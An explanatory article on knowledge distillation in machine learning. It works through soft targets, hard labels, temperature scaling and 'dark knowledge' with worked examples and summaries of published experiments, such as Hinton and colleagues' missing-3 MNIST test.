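# Soft targets, hard labels and dark knowledge in knowledge distillation

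## Teachers, students and the two kinds of target

Knowledge distillation is a machine learning method that trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually a large model that is expensive to run, or an ensemble, which is a group of models whose predictions are combined by voting or averaging. The student is usually a single smaller model. The method is widely used. Google, OpenAI and Amazon all offer it as a service, according to the July 2025 Quanta Magazine article *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*.

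A student can learn from a teacher's output in two forms. A soft target is the teacher's whole probability distribution over the possible answers to one input, while a hard label is a single answer. The soft target contains more information, but it is less clear what the extra information is or how much it helps the student.

### From scores to a loss

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Suppose a teacher has three classes, BMW, garbage truck and carrot, and its input is a photograph of a BMW. Its last layer computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Say the logits are 5, 2 and −2. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

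$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $e^5$ is about 148.4, $e^2$ about 7.4 and $e^{-2}$ about 0.14, which sum to 155.9. The probabilities are therefore 0.952 for the BMW, 0.047 for the garbage truck and a little under 0.001 for the carrot. These three numbers are the soft target. (Distillation often divides the logits by a "temperature" first, which flattens the distribution.) The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding ten to all three logits would not change them. The truck's logit is 4 higher than the carrot's, which makes the truck $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable.

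Training needs a number that measures how badly the student is doing, and the usual one is cross-entropy. If $p$ is the target and $q$ the student's distribution, it is

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

With a hard label the target is 1 for the named class and 0 for the rest, so the sum collapses to a single term, minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to that class. Take two students that agree about the BMW and disagree about everything else:

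| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot | Loss against the hard label "BMW" | Loss against the soft target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.001 | | |
| Student A | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.357 | 0.402 |
| Student B | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.357 | 0.559 |

Student B assigns the car a much higher probability of being a carrot than a truck, which increases its loss under the soft target but not under the hard label.

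The same difference affects how training changes the student's logits. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) derive the gradient of the cross-entropy in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave distillation its name. At ordinary temperature, the gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the target's, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. For the photograph of a BMW, the hard label gives Student B's garbage-truck logit a gradient of 0.01 − 0 = 0.01, so training pushes that logit down. The soft target gives a gradient of 0.01 − 0.047 = −0.037, so training pushes it up.

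Many papers state the loss as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i (\ln p_i - \ln q_i)$$

The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out the teacher's distribution is. In the example, that entropy is 0.198, so the KL divergence is 0.204 for Student A and 0.361 for Student B. The teacher stays fixed while the student trains, so its entropy is constant and the same student distribution minimizes both losses. When the student matches the teacher exactly, the KL divergence is zero and the cross-entropy is 0.198. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Putting Student A's first and the teacher's second gives 0.335 instead of 0.204.

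The inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher make up the transfer set. It can be the teacher's own training data or a fresh collection that nobody has labelled, since the teacher supplies the targets. Where true labels exist, people often use both. In *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) the loss for one input takes the form

$$\xi \cdot \ell(y_T, y_S) + (1-\xi) \cdot \ell(y, y_S)$$

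where $y_S$ is the student's prediction, $y_T$ the teacher's, $y$ the true label, and $\ell$ a loss such as cross-entropy. Setting $\xi$ to 1 gives pure distillation, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training with no teacher at all.

### Three things called a hard label

Researchers use "hard label" for three different targets, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

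The true label is the one the dataset's makers recorded, and it doesn't depend on the teacher. For the photograph above, it is "BMW".

The teacher's top answer is the class it gives the highest probability. In the example this is also "BMW", but when the teacher misclassifies a photograph, the student is trained on the mistake. The top answer can also be better than the true label. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, describe a picture of a wide landscape with a small cat in one corner. Pictures are routinely cropped at random during training, and a crop that leaves the cat out is still labelled "cat", but the teacher's top answer can change with the crop.

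A sampled answer is a random draw from the teacher's distribution. In a thousand draws for the BMW photograph, about 952 would be BMW, 47 garbage truck and one carrot. In work on language models, "hard label" usually means a token (a word or piece of a word) sampled from the teacher in this way. One draw reveals very little about the distribution, but Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, point out that the loss on a sampled answer is an unbiased estimate of the cross-entropy with the full distribution. Student A's loss is 0.357 when the draw is BMW, 1.238 when it is garbage truck and 4.605 when it is carrot, and weighting these by the teacher's probabilities gives 0.402, the cross-entropy with the full distribution. The loss on the teacher's top answer is not an unbiased estimate, because the top answer for this photograph is always BMW.

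A hard label can be the true label, the teacher's most probable class, or a class sampled from the teacher's distribution. Only the last two depend on the teacher. Of those, only sampling, repeated enough times, also conveys the teacher's probabilities for the other classes.

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, calculated how fast a student can approach its teacher when there are $|S|$ possible inputs, $|A|$ possible answers and $n$ training examples. They measured the remaining error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The worst-case error shrinks like $\sqrt{|S||A|/n}$ when the student learns from sampled answers, and like $|S|/n$ when it learns from full distributions. Cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many sampled answers but only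 ten times as many soft targets, and the rate for soft targets doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. Their student is in effect a lookup table with a separate entry for every input, so what it learns about one input doesn't help with any other. Real networks generalise from one input to another, and these rates leave out whatever soft targets contribute to that.

Zhao and Zhu also specify that their hard labels differ from Hinton's. In the 2015 paper, the hard targets are the correct labels from the dataset, and most published comparisons have followed that usage. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024), for example, compares a teacher's soft labels with the "original (hard) labels". Hinton and colleagues also used the true labels in their classic experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A small network made 146 test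 errors when trained only on the true labels and 74 when it also had to match the soft targets of a larger network, which itself made 67. They did not train the small network on the larger network's top answers. Replacing the true labels with those answers would probably have made little difference here, because a good MNIST model is almost always right.

On harder data, the teacher's answers do not always match the dataset's. The usual comparison then changes two things at once, because the student switches from the dataset's answers to the teacher's and from single answers to distributions. Either change could cause an improvement.

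An early paper separates the two. Zeng and Martinez, in *Using A Neural Network to Approximate An Ensemble of Classifiers*, published in 2000, took ensembles of ten small networks and trained a single network to imitate each ensemble. The transfer set was 500 artificial inputs, which they generated from the statistics of the original training data. They labelled these inputs once with the class that won the ensemble's vote and once with the share of votes for every class. Averaged over 16 datasets, a single network trained on the true labels got 77.1% of test cases right. Imitating the winning class brought this to 78.1%, and imitating the vote shares to 78.8%, against 78.9% for the ensemble itself. Someone who had run only the usual comparison would have credited the distribution with the whole gain of 1.7 points, when 0.7 is the part that the distribution adds to the top answer. (The other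 point is itself a mixture, since the artificial inputs came in at the same step as the ensemble's answers.)

Later results with top answers are mixed. In *SLaM* (2023), on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, students trained on top answers did worse than students trained on soft targets. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, students trained on top answers did about as well and sometimes better. The CelebA task had only two classes, so each image had just one wrong answer and the soft targets had no wrong answers to rank. The CelebA student also had a different architecture from the teacher, which may have made the teacher's probabilities less useful.

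*Distilling Double Descent* (2021) argues on theoretical grounds that hard labels can be enough when the teacher labels a large pool of unlabelled examples. The argument holds even if the teacher's probabilities are poor, as long as it still gives the most likely class the highest probability.

The result that looks worst for soft targets comes from Touvron and colleagues, who trained an image transformer on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. The student reached 81.8% accuracy with true labels alone, 81.8% with a teacher's soft targets and 83.0% with the teacher's top answers. But both distillation losses, as they define them, also include the true label. The teacher's term has a weight of 0.1 in the soft loss, before a correction for temperature, and 0.5 in the hard one. The soft-target student was therefore training mostly on true labels, which might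 be why it scored the same as the student with no teacher. The experiment shows that top answers can work very well, but it is weaker evidence that soft targets work badly.

### Where the idea came from

Distillation is older than the 2015 paper to which Quanta Magazine traces it. By the time Zeng and Martinez wrote, other researchers had used the top answers of a trained network or an ensemble to train simpler models such as decision trees. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published a method they called model compression. They passed unlabelled data through a large ensemble and trained a small neural network on the ensemble's scores rather than on the original labels. The small networks had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and were often just as accurate. In 2014 Jimmy Ba and Caruana used the same approach to train shallow networks to mimic deep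 ones.

The phrase "dark knowledge" also dates from that year, when it was the title of a talk by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, all then at Google. Hinton meant it as an analogy with dark matter. Vinyals told Quanta that they started from a weakness in ordinary training, which penalized "confusing a dog with a fox" as much as confusing a dog with a pizza. The three suspected that large ensembles already contained information about which mistakes were less bad.

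Hinton, Vinyals and Dean note in their slides, *Dark knowledge*, that a hard target naming one of $N$ classes puts at most $\log N$ bits of constraint on the function the student is learning. That is about 1.6 bits for three classes and ten for a thousand. One slide gives an ensemble's output for a picture of a dog as 0.9 for dog, 0.1 for cat, one in a million for cow and one in a billion for car. The hard target for the same picture is 1 for dog and 0 for the other three classes. Dark knowledge, in this sense, is the information in a teacher's outputs beyond its top answer.

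The paper followed in 2015, after a conference had rejected it. It credits Caruana and his collaborators with showing that the knowledge of a large ensemble can be transferred to a single small model. Its method differs from theirs mainly in the target. Theirs trains the student to match the teacher's logits by squared error, while Hinton's trains it to match probabilities softened by a high temperature.

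The three classes used above also come from an example in the paper. A good image model gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. Training rewarded only the probability of the correct answer, so the model learned to rank these two mistakes as a side effect of learning to get the answer right. Hinton and colleagues took such ratios as evidence of how the model generalises, and therefore as worth passing on to a student.

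Hinton and colleagues proposed thinking of a trained network's knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors" rather than as the values of its parameters. If the knowledge were the parameter values, it would be hard to see how a student with fewer parameters, or a different architecture, could have the same knowledge. On the mapping view, the 0.047 for the garbage truck is as much a part of the teacher's knowledge as the 0.952 for the BMW, and a student that learns only to answer "BMW" has learned only part of the mapping. The missing part may not be useful, however, and a small student may not be able to learn it. Hinton and colleagues noted in their 2015 paper that the small model typically cannot match the soft targets exactly. This leaves open what the distribution contains that the answer does not, and whether the student learns it.

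## How temperature makes small probabilities count

A soft target can contain information that has almost no effect on training. For the dog picture in the slides by Hinton and colleagues, the ensemble rated cow (one in a million) a thousand times more probable than car (one in a billion). A student that swaps these two probabilities but is otherwise perfect has a KL divergence from the ensemble of about 0.000007. A student that has cow and car right but gives 0.89 to dog and 0.11 to cat, instead of 0.9 and 0.1, has a KL divergence of about 0.0005, some 75 times larger. Correcting this error of one percentage point therefore reduces the loss much more than correcting the swap, and for learning about cow and car, the soft target is nearly equivalent to a hard label.

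### Dividing the logits by T

The remedy in the 2015 paper is to divide every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. If the teacher's logits are $v_i$, the softened target is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

and $T = 1$ gives the ordinary probabilities. Dividing by $T$ shrinks every gap between logits by the same factor. The effect is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At $T = 5$ the ratio of cow to car falls from 1,000 to the fifth root of 1,000, which is about 4. The order of the answers stays the same.

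| Temperature | Dog | Cat | Cow | Car | Gap between the cow and car gradients, times T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.580 | 0.374 | 0.037 | 0.009 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.129 | 1.07 |
| High-temperature limit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.73 |

(The softened values on the original slide are schematic, since they add up to 0.555 rather than 1.) At $T = 5$, swapping cow and car becomes by far the worse mistake, with a KL divergence of 0.039 compared with 0.00005 for the slip about dog and cat.

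The student uses the same temperature as the teacher during training and $T = 1$ afterwards. If it could match the softened target exactly, its logits would equal the teacher's up to a constant, so it would match the teacher at every other temperature too, and the choice of $T$ would make no difference. The choice matters because real students don't match the target exactly, and the temperature determines which of their errors increase the loss most.

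### The gradient and the factor of T²

Let $z_i$ be the student's logits and $q_i$ its softened probabilities. Since $\ln q_j = z_j/T - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$ and the teacher's probabilities add up to 1, the cross-entropy is

$$C = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_j p_j z_j + \ln \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

Differentiating with respect to $z_i$, the first term gives $-p_i/T$ and the second gives $q_i/T$, so

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

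If a student starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of the four answers, the gradients for cow and car at $T = 1$ are both 0.25 to within a millionth, so training pushes the two logits down almost equally. At $T = 5$ the gradients are 0.0425 for cow and 0.0481 for car, a gap of 0.0056.

The gap has grown, but the gradients have become smaller. One factor of $1/T$ appears in the formula, and a second comes from $q_i - p_i$, which shrinks as the temperature rises because both distributions flatten. The gradients therefore fall roughly as $1/T^2$, and Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss by $T^2$ to compensate. At $T = 5$, this increases the gap from 0.0056 to 0.14.

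The correction matters most when the loss also contains the true label $y$, as it usually does:

$$L = (1-\xi)\,H(y, q^{(1)}) + \xi\,T^2\,H(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)})$$

The superscripts give the temperature, and $\xi$ is again the weight on the teacher. The label term uses the same student logits at a temperature of 1. Without the $T^2$, the largest soft-target gradient in the dog example at $T = 20$ would be about 0.006, compared with 0.75 from the true label. Even with equal weights on the two terms, the student would then train almost entirely on the true label, and a comparison of temperatures would mainly measure the effect of changing the balance between the terms.

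Hinton and colleagues added the label term because an imperfect student does better when its errors lean towards the correct answer. They generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the labels than on the soft targets. In their slides, they add that gradients from the soft targets vary much less from one example to the next than those from the labels.

Later work makes the label term look less necessary. In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) found that test accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose as they moved weight from the labels to the teacher, and they dropped the labels for most of their experiments. For language models, where the "true label" is the next token of the training text, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the student's loss was mostly flat once the teacher's term had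 more than half the weight. Giving the true tokens more weight helped only when the teacher was particularly weak. In *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024) got their best result with 10% of the weight on the true tokens, a 3.6% improvement over ordinary pretraining compared with 1.6% for the teacher alone. But the improvement varied erratically between neighbouring weights (2.9% at a teacher weight of 0.7, 2.0% at 0.8), so the advantage may be partly luck.

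### From top answers to logits

At a high temperature the loss takes a simpler form. When $x$ is small, $e^x$ is approximately $1 + x$. Subtract the mean from each model's logits, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so that both sets add up to zero. With $N$ answers the softened probabilities become

$$q_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{z_i}{T}\right), \qquad p_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{v_i}{T}\right)$$

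and the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

Multiplying this by $T^2$ gives the gradient of $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (z_i - v_i)^2$, so distillation at a high temperature approximates the squared-error logit matching of Caruana and his collaborators. In the dog example, the zero-mean logits are 9.1, 6.9, −4.6 and −11.5. Car now has the largest gradient of the four, although the teacher gives it the smallest probability.

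Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, had argued for using logits on similar grounds. In their example, a teacher gives three classes probabilities of about 0.9999, 0.00004 and 0.000000002, which correspond to evenly spaced logits of 30, 20 and 10. Training on the logits prevents a student from ignoring the last two classes, as it easily could if trained on the probabilities. They also noted that logits of 10, 0 and −10 give the same three probabilities. In their view, the teacher has modelled these two cases differently, and only direct logit matching passes that difference on to the student.

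Kim and colleagues derived the high-temperature limit without assuming that the student's logits average zero, and found that the loss then constrains only the differences between logits. In practice, the student's mean logit drifted away from zero as the temperature rose, but this had little effect on accuracy in their CIFAR-100 experiments. Their smallest student reached 72.7% with true labels alone. Soft targets raised this only to 72.9% at $T = 1$, but to 74.9% at $T = 5$ and 75.2% at $T = 20$. The student reached 75.5% both in the high-temperature limit and with squared error on the logits.

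Kim and colleagues also worked out the opposite limit. As $T$ approaches zero, the softmax puts all its probability on the largest logit, and the gradient (suitably rescaled) depends only on whether the student's top answer agrees with the teacher's. *Let the Data Decide* (2026), a study of continued pretraining for language models, uses this limit as its hard-label baseline. Soft targets and top answers are therefore two settings of the same loss, which matches the teacher's top answer as $T$ approaches zero and its logits as $T$ grows large.

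### Are very negative logits noise?

Even if small probabilities are informative, the highest possible temperature may not be best. Hinton and colleagues point out that the teacher's training hardly constrains its most negative logits. Once the teacher gives an incorrect class such as car a probability of one in a billion, the gradient on that class's logit is also one in a billion, so whether the probability ends up ten times higher or lower may be mostly an accident. High temperatures make the student copy these accidents. But the same logits might also hold real knowledge, and Hinton and colleagues left the question of which effect is larger to experiments.

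Its own evidence comes from the MNIST experiment, in which soft targets at $T = 20$ cut a small network's test errors from 146 to 74, against 67 for its teacher. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and trained with strong regularisation on images shifted by up to two pixels. The student had two layers of 800 units and never saw a shifted image, yet the soft targets removed 72 of its 79 extra errors. (The student with 146 errors had no regularisation at all, so some of the gain may have come simply from having a regulariser.)

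The best temperature depended on the size of the student. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above $T = 8$ gave similar results. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures of 2.5 to 4 worked better than higher or lower ones. Hinton and colleagues concluded that ignoring the very negative logits can help when a student is much too small to learn everything. Those logits may still contain real information, which a student with 30 units may have to leave out.

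Kim and colleagues came closer to testing for noise by using a teacher whose training they stopped after ten passes through the data, when it classified only 54% of its training images correctly. Students of this teacher did best at $T = 0.5$, with 52.1% accuracy on the test set. Their accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, reaching 49.2% with direct logit matching. Low temperatures also did best when they trained a teacher on randomly corrupted labels. In both cases the teacher's top answers were more reliable than the rest of its output.

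Small differences between a good teacher's probabilities can remain useful even when a high temperature makes them nearly equal. In *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, Frank and Davis (2026) trained image classifiers at nine temperatures from 1 to 40, using only the teacher's outputs as targets. At $T = 10$, the top class in the average target was less than 0.01 above the others, and the lowest-ranked classes differed from one another by less than 0.0001. To test whether these differences still mattered, they kept the teacher's highest probabilities and shuffled the rest among the remaining classes. They concluded from the resulting students' accuracy that the differences still conveyed useful relationships between classes.

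They also found that high temperatures hurt on a dataset of car models. Their teachers had first trained on ImageNet, which has only broad vehicle classes such as "passenger car". To test whether the broad classes were the cause, they built two bird datasets of 52 classes each. One used ImageNet's own bird classes, and the other split some of these into finer ones, such as black vulture and king vulture. Accuracy rose with temperature on the first and fell on the second. Very small probabilities seem to be worth copying only when the teacher has learned how the classes relate.

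### Choosing a temperature

For image classifiers, Frank and Davis recommend higher temperatures than most people use, if the student trains for a long time and the teacher was pretrained broadly and fine-tuned only lightly. The gains are modest. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 student's accuracy rose from 84.2% at $T = 1$ to 85.0% at $T = 20$. When the teacher had trained from scratch on the target dataset, $T = 1$ was often best. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues' students did best at high temperatures even with an ordinary CIFAR-100 network as the teacher.

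Frank and Davis also found that with plain stochastic gradient descent, low temperatures worked better in short runs and high temperatures in long ones. With AdamW, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, the temperature mattered less. Their loss has no $T^2$ factor, so a higher temperature also makes the steps of plain gradient descent smaller, which could explain at least part of the pattern.

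A single temperature may not suit every example. Luong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation*, measured the entropy of softened targets on CIFAR-100, where a uniform distribution has an entropy of 4.6. At one fixed temperature, some targets were too sharp, with entropy near or below 2.0, and others were almost uniform, with entropy as high as 4.5. Raising the temperature from 4 to 5 for only the sharpest 5% of targets improved all four student networks they tried, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Using ordinary cross-entropy instead of soft targets for those examples worked about as well, with gains of 0.1 to 0.9 points. Their method sets each example's temperature in proportion to its largest logit.

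Other researchers have had less success with variable temperatures. *Dynamic Temperature Scheduler for Knowledge Distillation* (2025) proposes changing $T$ during training. But Frank and Davis compared seven alternatives to the standard loss, several of which adjust the temperature, and found none consistently better than a fixed, shared temperature. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), which distils on blends of pairs of images, found no clear advantage in an adaptive temperature, and accuracy in its experiments fell slightly as $T$ rose from 4 to 10.

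In language-model pretraining, the best temperatures are lower. *Distillation Scaling Laws* tested values from 0.5 to 10 on students of 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, and $T = 1$ was best at every size. Values above 3 made the students worse, especially the smaller ones. The paper's explanation is that a sentence usually has many valid continuations, so the student should learn the teacher's probabilities themselves. Peng and colleagues, with a 1.9-billion-parameter student, found improvements of 1.6% to 2.7% at temperatures of 2 and below, almost none at 5, and 1.0% at 10.

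Part of the reason may be the number of possible answers. Suppose one token's logit is 15 above those of 32,000 other tokens, all equal. That token has a probability of 0.99 at $T = 1$ but only 0.0006 at $T = 5$. If there were nine other tokens instead, its probability at $T = 5$ would still be 0.69. The speech experiments in the 2015 paper fit this account. Their model had 14,000 outputs, and 2 was the best of the temperatures 1, 2, 5 and 10.

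Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, show that the answer also depends on the loss. Forward KL puts the teacher's distribution first, as in the formulas above. Many recent methods use reverse KL, which puts the student's first and has the gradient

$$\frac{q_i}{T^2}\left(\Delta_i - \sum_j q_j \Delta_j\right), \qquad \Delta_i = z_i - v_i$$

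The temperature changes the weights on the logit gaps $\Delta_i$ and the overall scale, but not the gaps themselves, so reverse KL should gain less from softening. In one experiment, a small GPT-2 student wrote text and a larger GPT-2 scored each next token (on-policy distillation). With forward KL, the student's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 17.0 at $T = 1$ to 21.2 at $T = 3.5$. With reverse KL, it rose only from 20.0 to 20.4 at $T = 1.5$, then fell at higher temperatures.

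Luong and Chen's results on newer models don't support their conclusion that forward KL overtakes reverse KL at the right temperature. For Llama 3.2, tuning the temperature raised forward KL's score from 22.9 to 26.1, but reverse KL scored 27.2 at $T = 1$. For Qwen3, tuned forward KL scored 26.7 and reverse KL at $T = 1$ scored 29.0.

There is still little evidence on how temperature affects on-policy training on mathematics problems. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) found that $T = 1$ worked better than two lower temperatures but did not test higher ones. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested five teacher temperatures, with one training run each, and found that the intermediate ones produced the strongest students.

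## What the wrong answers say about similarity

A high temperature is useful only if the small probabilities contain something worth learning. Hinton and colleagues give an example with two handwritten 2s. For the first, a teacher gives 3 a probability of one in a million and 7 a probability of one in a billion. For the second, the two probabilities are swapped. Both times the teacher gives 2 a probability close to one, but the first 2 looks more like a 3 and the second more like a 7. The real outputs in their slides are messier, with one 2 that resembles a 1 and not much else, one that resembles 0, 3, 7 and 8, and one that resembles 4 and 7.

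Averaging the soft targets of many 2s shows which digits 2s tend to resemble, but only the individual soft targets show that a particular 2 looks somewhat like a 7. The slides describe an older way of supplying similarity information, in which the labels are arranged in a tree and a model is trained to predict every label on the path to the root. According to the slides, this helped much less than soft targets from a good model, and no tree can represent visual similarity well. A tree gives the class "2" one fixed position, even though some 2s are close to 3s and others are close to 7s.

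### How a 2 can teach a student about 3s

A student's last layer computes the logit for digit $k$ as

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer for image $x$, $w_k$ is a list of weights for digit $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. To match the teacher on the first 2, the student needs a 3 logit that is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, higher than its 7 logit. On the second 2 it needs the reverse. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

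$$(w_3 - w_7)\cdot\big(h(x_1) - h(x_2)\big) \approx 13.8$$

The student can satisfy this only if its hidden activations differ between the two images and the weights for 3 and 7 respond to the difference. The hard label is "2" for both images, so a student trained on hard labels can give them identical activations without penalty. Soft targets for 2s therefore train the weights for 3 and 7 as well as those for 2. The biases do not appear in the equation.

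### Similarity between classes

Other work also finds the class-level part of this structure. *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) averaged a teacher's soft targets over all images with the same top answer in TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The remaining probabilities formed clusters that matched WordNet, a dictionary that linguists organised by meaning.

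In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) compared a large teacher's average soft target for each CIFAR-100 class with how often a smaller network, trained without a teacher, mistook images of that class for each of the others. Leaving out the correct class, the correlation between the two sets of numbers was about 0.85, although the overlap in the exact probabilities was only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. So top answers alone reveal a fair amount of class-level similarity to someone who also has the true labels and tallies the errors.

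These averages alone don't seem to help much. Kang and Kim trained networks partly on a running tally of each network's own confusions, with one soft target per class instead of one per image. After 200 epochs (passes through the data), a ResNet-18 was 1.0 points more accurate than with true labels, and three other networks were within about 0.3 points either way. The larger gains they report compare 300 epochs of the new method with 200 of the old. When the ResNet-18 trained on the confusions for 170 of its 200 epochs, its accuracy fell from 75.6% to 66.3%. Kang and Kim blame spurious confusions, such as bird with car, which this kind of training reinforces. Averages from a good teacher might work better than a network's own confusions.

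### The missing 3

Hinton and colleagues' 2015 paper gives evidence that soft targets contain information about the similarity between classes. They removed every 3 from the MNIST transfer set and trained the small student network on the rest, but the soft target for every remaining image still included a probability for 3.

This student made 206 errors on the 10,000 test images, 133 of them on the 1,010 test 3s, so it recognised 87% of the 3s before any correction. Most of the errors came from a bias for 3 that was much too low. When Hinton and colleagues raised that bias by 3.5, the total fell to 109 errors, 14 of them on 3s, and the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s. The same network had made 74 errors when its transfer set included 3s, so never seeing a 3 added 35 errors even after the correction.

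| Student | Errors on 3s | Errors on other digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 3s in the transfer set | 133 | 73 | 206 |
| Same student, bias for 3 raised by 3.5 | 14 | 95 | 109 |
| All digits in the transfer set | not reported | not reported | 74 |

Raising the bias by 3.5 multiplies the odds of 3 against every other digit by about 33 for every image. The images keep the same order by 3 logit, so the change can't make the student better at telling which ones look like 3s. The student must have learned what a 3 looks like from the 3-like features of other digits, as the equation above would lead us to expect. The equation also suggests why the bias was too low. Comparisons between images constrain the weights, but the bias depends on the overall level of the 3 logit, and no image in the transfer set required that logit to be high.

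Hinton and colleagues chose the correction of 3.5 because it gave the fewest errors on the test set, which contains labelled 3s. Without labelled 3s, they could not have found this value, although a rough idea of how common 3s are might have been enough to get close. Fitting one number to 10,000 images leaves little room for overfitting, so the 98.6% figure is probably only slightly too high. The soft targets gave the student most of what it needed to recognise a 3, including its shape, but not the threshold for classifying an image as one.

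"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" doesn't report the same experiment with hard labels, but the result is easy to predict. If no image were labeled 3, training would push the 3 logit down on every image, and pushing it down less on images that look like 3s would not reduce the loss.

In a second run, the student trained on only 7s and 8s and misclassified 47.3% of the full test set. Lowering the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, again the best value on the test set, reduced this to 13.2%. This correction is much bigger than the first and cuts the odds of a 7 or an 8 by a factor of about 2,000. Only about a fifth of the test images are 7s and 8s, so even if the student got all of those right, it must have recognised at least 40% of the other digits before the correction and at least 83% after it, despite seeing none of them in training.

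### Later tests with missing examples

MNIST is an easy dataset, and its digits are made from the same few strokes. Qin and colleagues ran a similar test on TinyImageNet. They randomly chose 1, 10 or 50 training images per class and labelled them with a teacher trained on the full dataset. In one condition, they removed all images of a single class but left that class's probabilities in the soft targets of the other images. In the other, they kept the class's images and their full soft targets but set the class's probability to zero in the soft targets of all other images.

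Removing the images lowered accuracy on the class only a little compared with a student trained with nothing removed. Removing the probabilities lowered it much more. Accuracy fell to zero with one image per class and began to catch up only at 50 images per class. Qin and colleagues conclude that the information in the labels matters more than the images.

The comparison is imperfect, partly because a probability of zero is itself false information, implying that no other image resembles the class at all. For the smallest transfer sets, the best teacher had also stopped training early and classified only 19% of test images correctly. Its top answer for a photograph of a German shepherd was bison, at 2%, so a class's one remaining image may have given the student hardly any reason to choose that class. The untouched student was also poor at this size, with 7.6% accuracy. The result for removed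 images at 10 and 50 per class is more convincing, and it repeats the missing-3 finding on photographs. It includes no bias correction, perhaps because these uncertain teachers gave the missing class a fair amount of probability on other images.

In theory, a student can learn more classes than it has examples. *'Less Than One'-Shot Learning* (Sucholutsky and Schonlau, 2020) shows this for a version of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new point from the closest examples. Suppose there are three classes but only two examples, one at each end of a line. The left example has the soft label (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the right one has (0, 0.4, 0.6). If the classifier blends the two labels according to how close each example is, a point in the middle gets (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The second class wins there and throughout the middle third of the line, although it is neither example's top class.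 A follow-up, *One Line To Rule Them All* (2021), notes that two such examples can separate any finite number of classes if those classes lie roughly along a line. These labels were designed for the purpose, so the result shows what soft labels can express but not what trained teachers' outputs usually contain.

### How far down the ranking the information goes

Qin and colleagues tested whether, with hundreds of classes, the information about similarity is concentrated in the first few wrong answers or spread over all of them. They sorted each soft target from most to least probable, swapped the value at one rank with the value at the bottom, and trained a new student. Swapping a top-ranked value greatly reduced the student's accuracy, but swapping one further down made little difference, and they describe those lower values as noise.

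Another of their experiments suggests otherwise. They kept the 32 highest probabilities for each image from a teacher trained for only seven epochs, and set the other 168 to zero. A student needed about 10 images per class to match this teacher when it was trained on the full soft targets, and about 40 when it was trained on only the top 32.

The two results are compatible if the lower ranks matter collectively but not individually. Swapping two tiny probabilities barely changes the target, so the first test can't detect information spread thinly over many classes. Cutting the tail removes 168 values at once, and this teacher, with a test accuracy of 11%, probably put much of its probability there. The top ranks contain the most information per class, but these results and the shuffling experiment by Frank and Davis suggest that the lower ranks are useful too.

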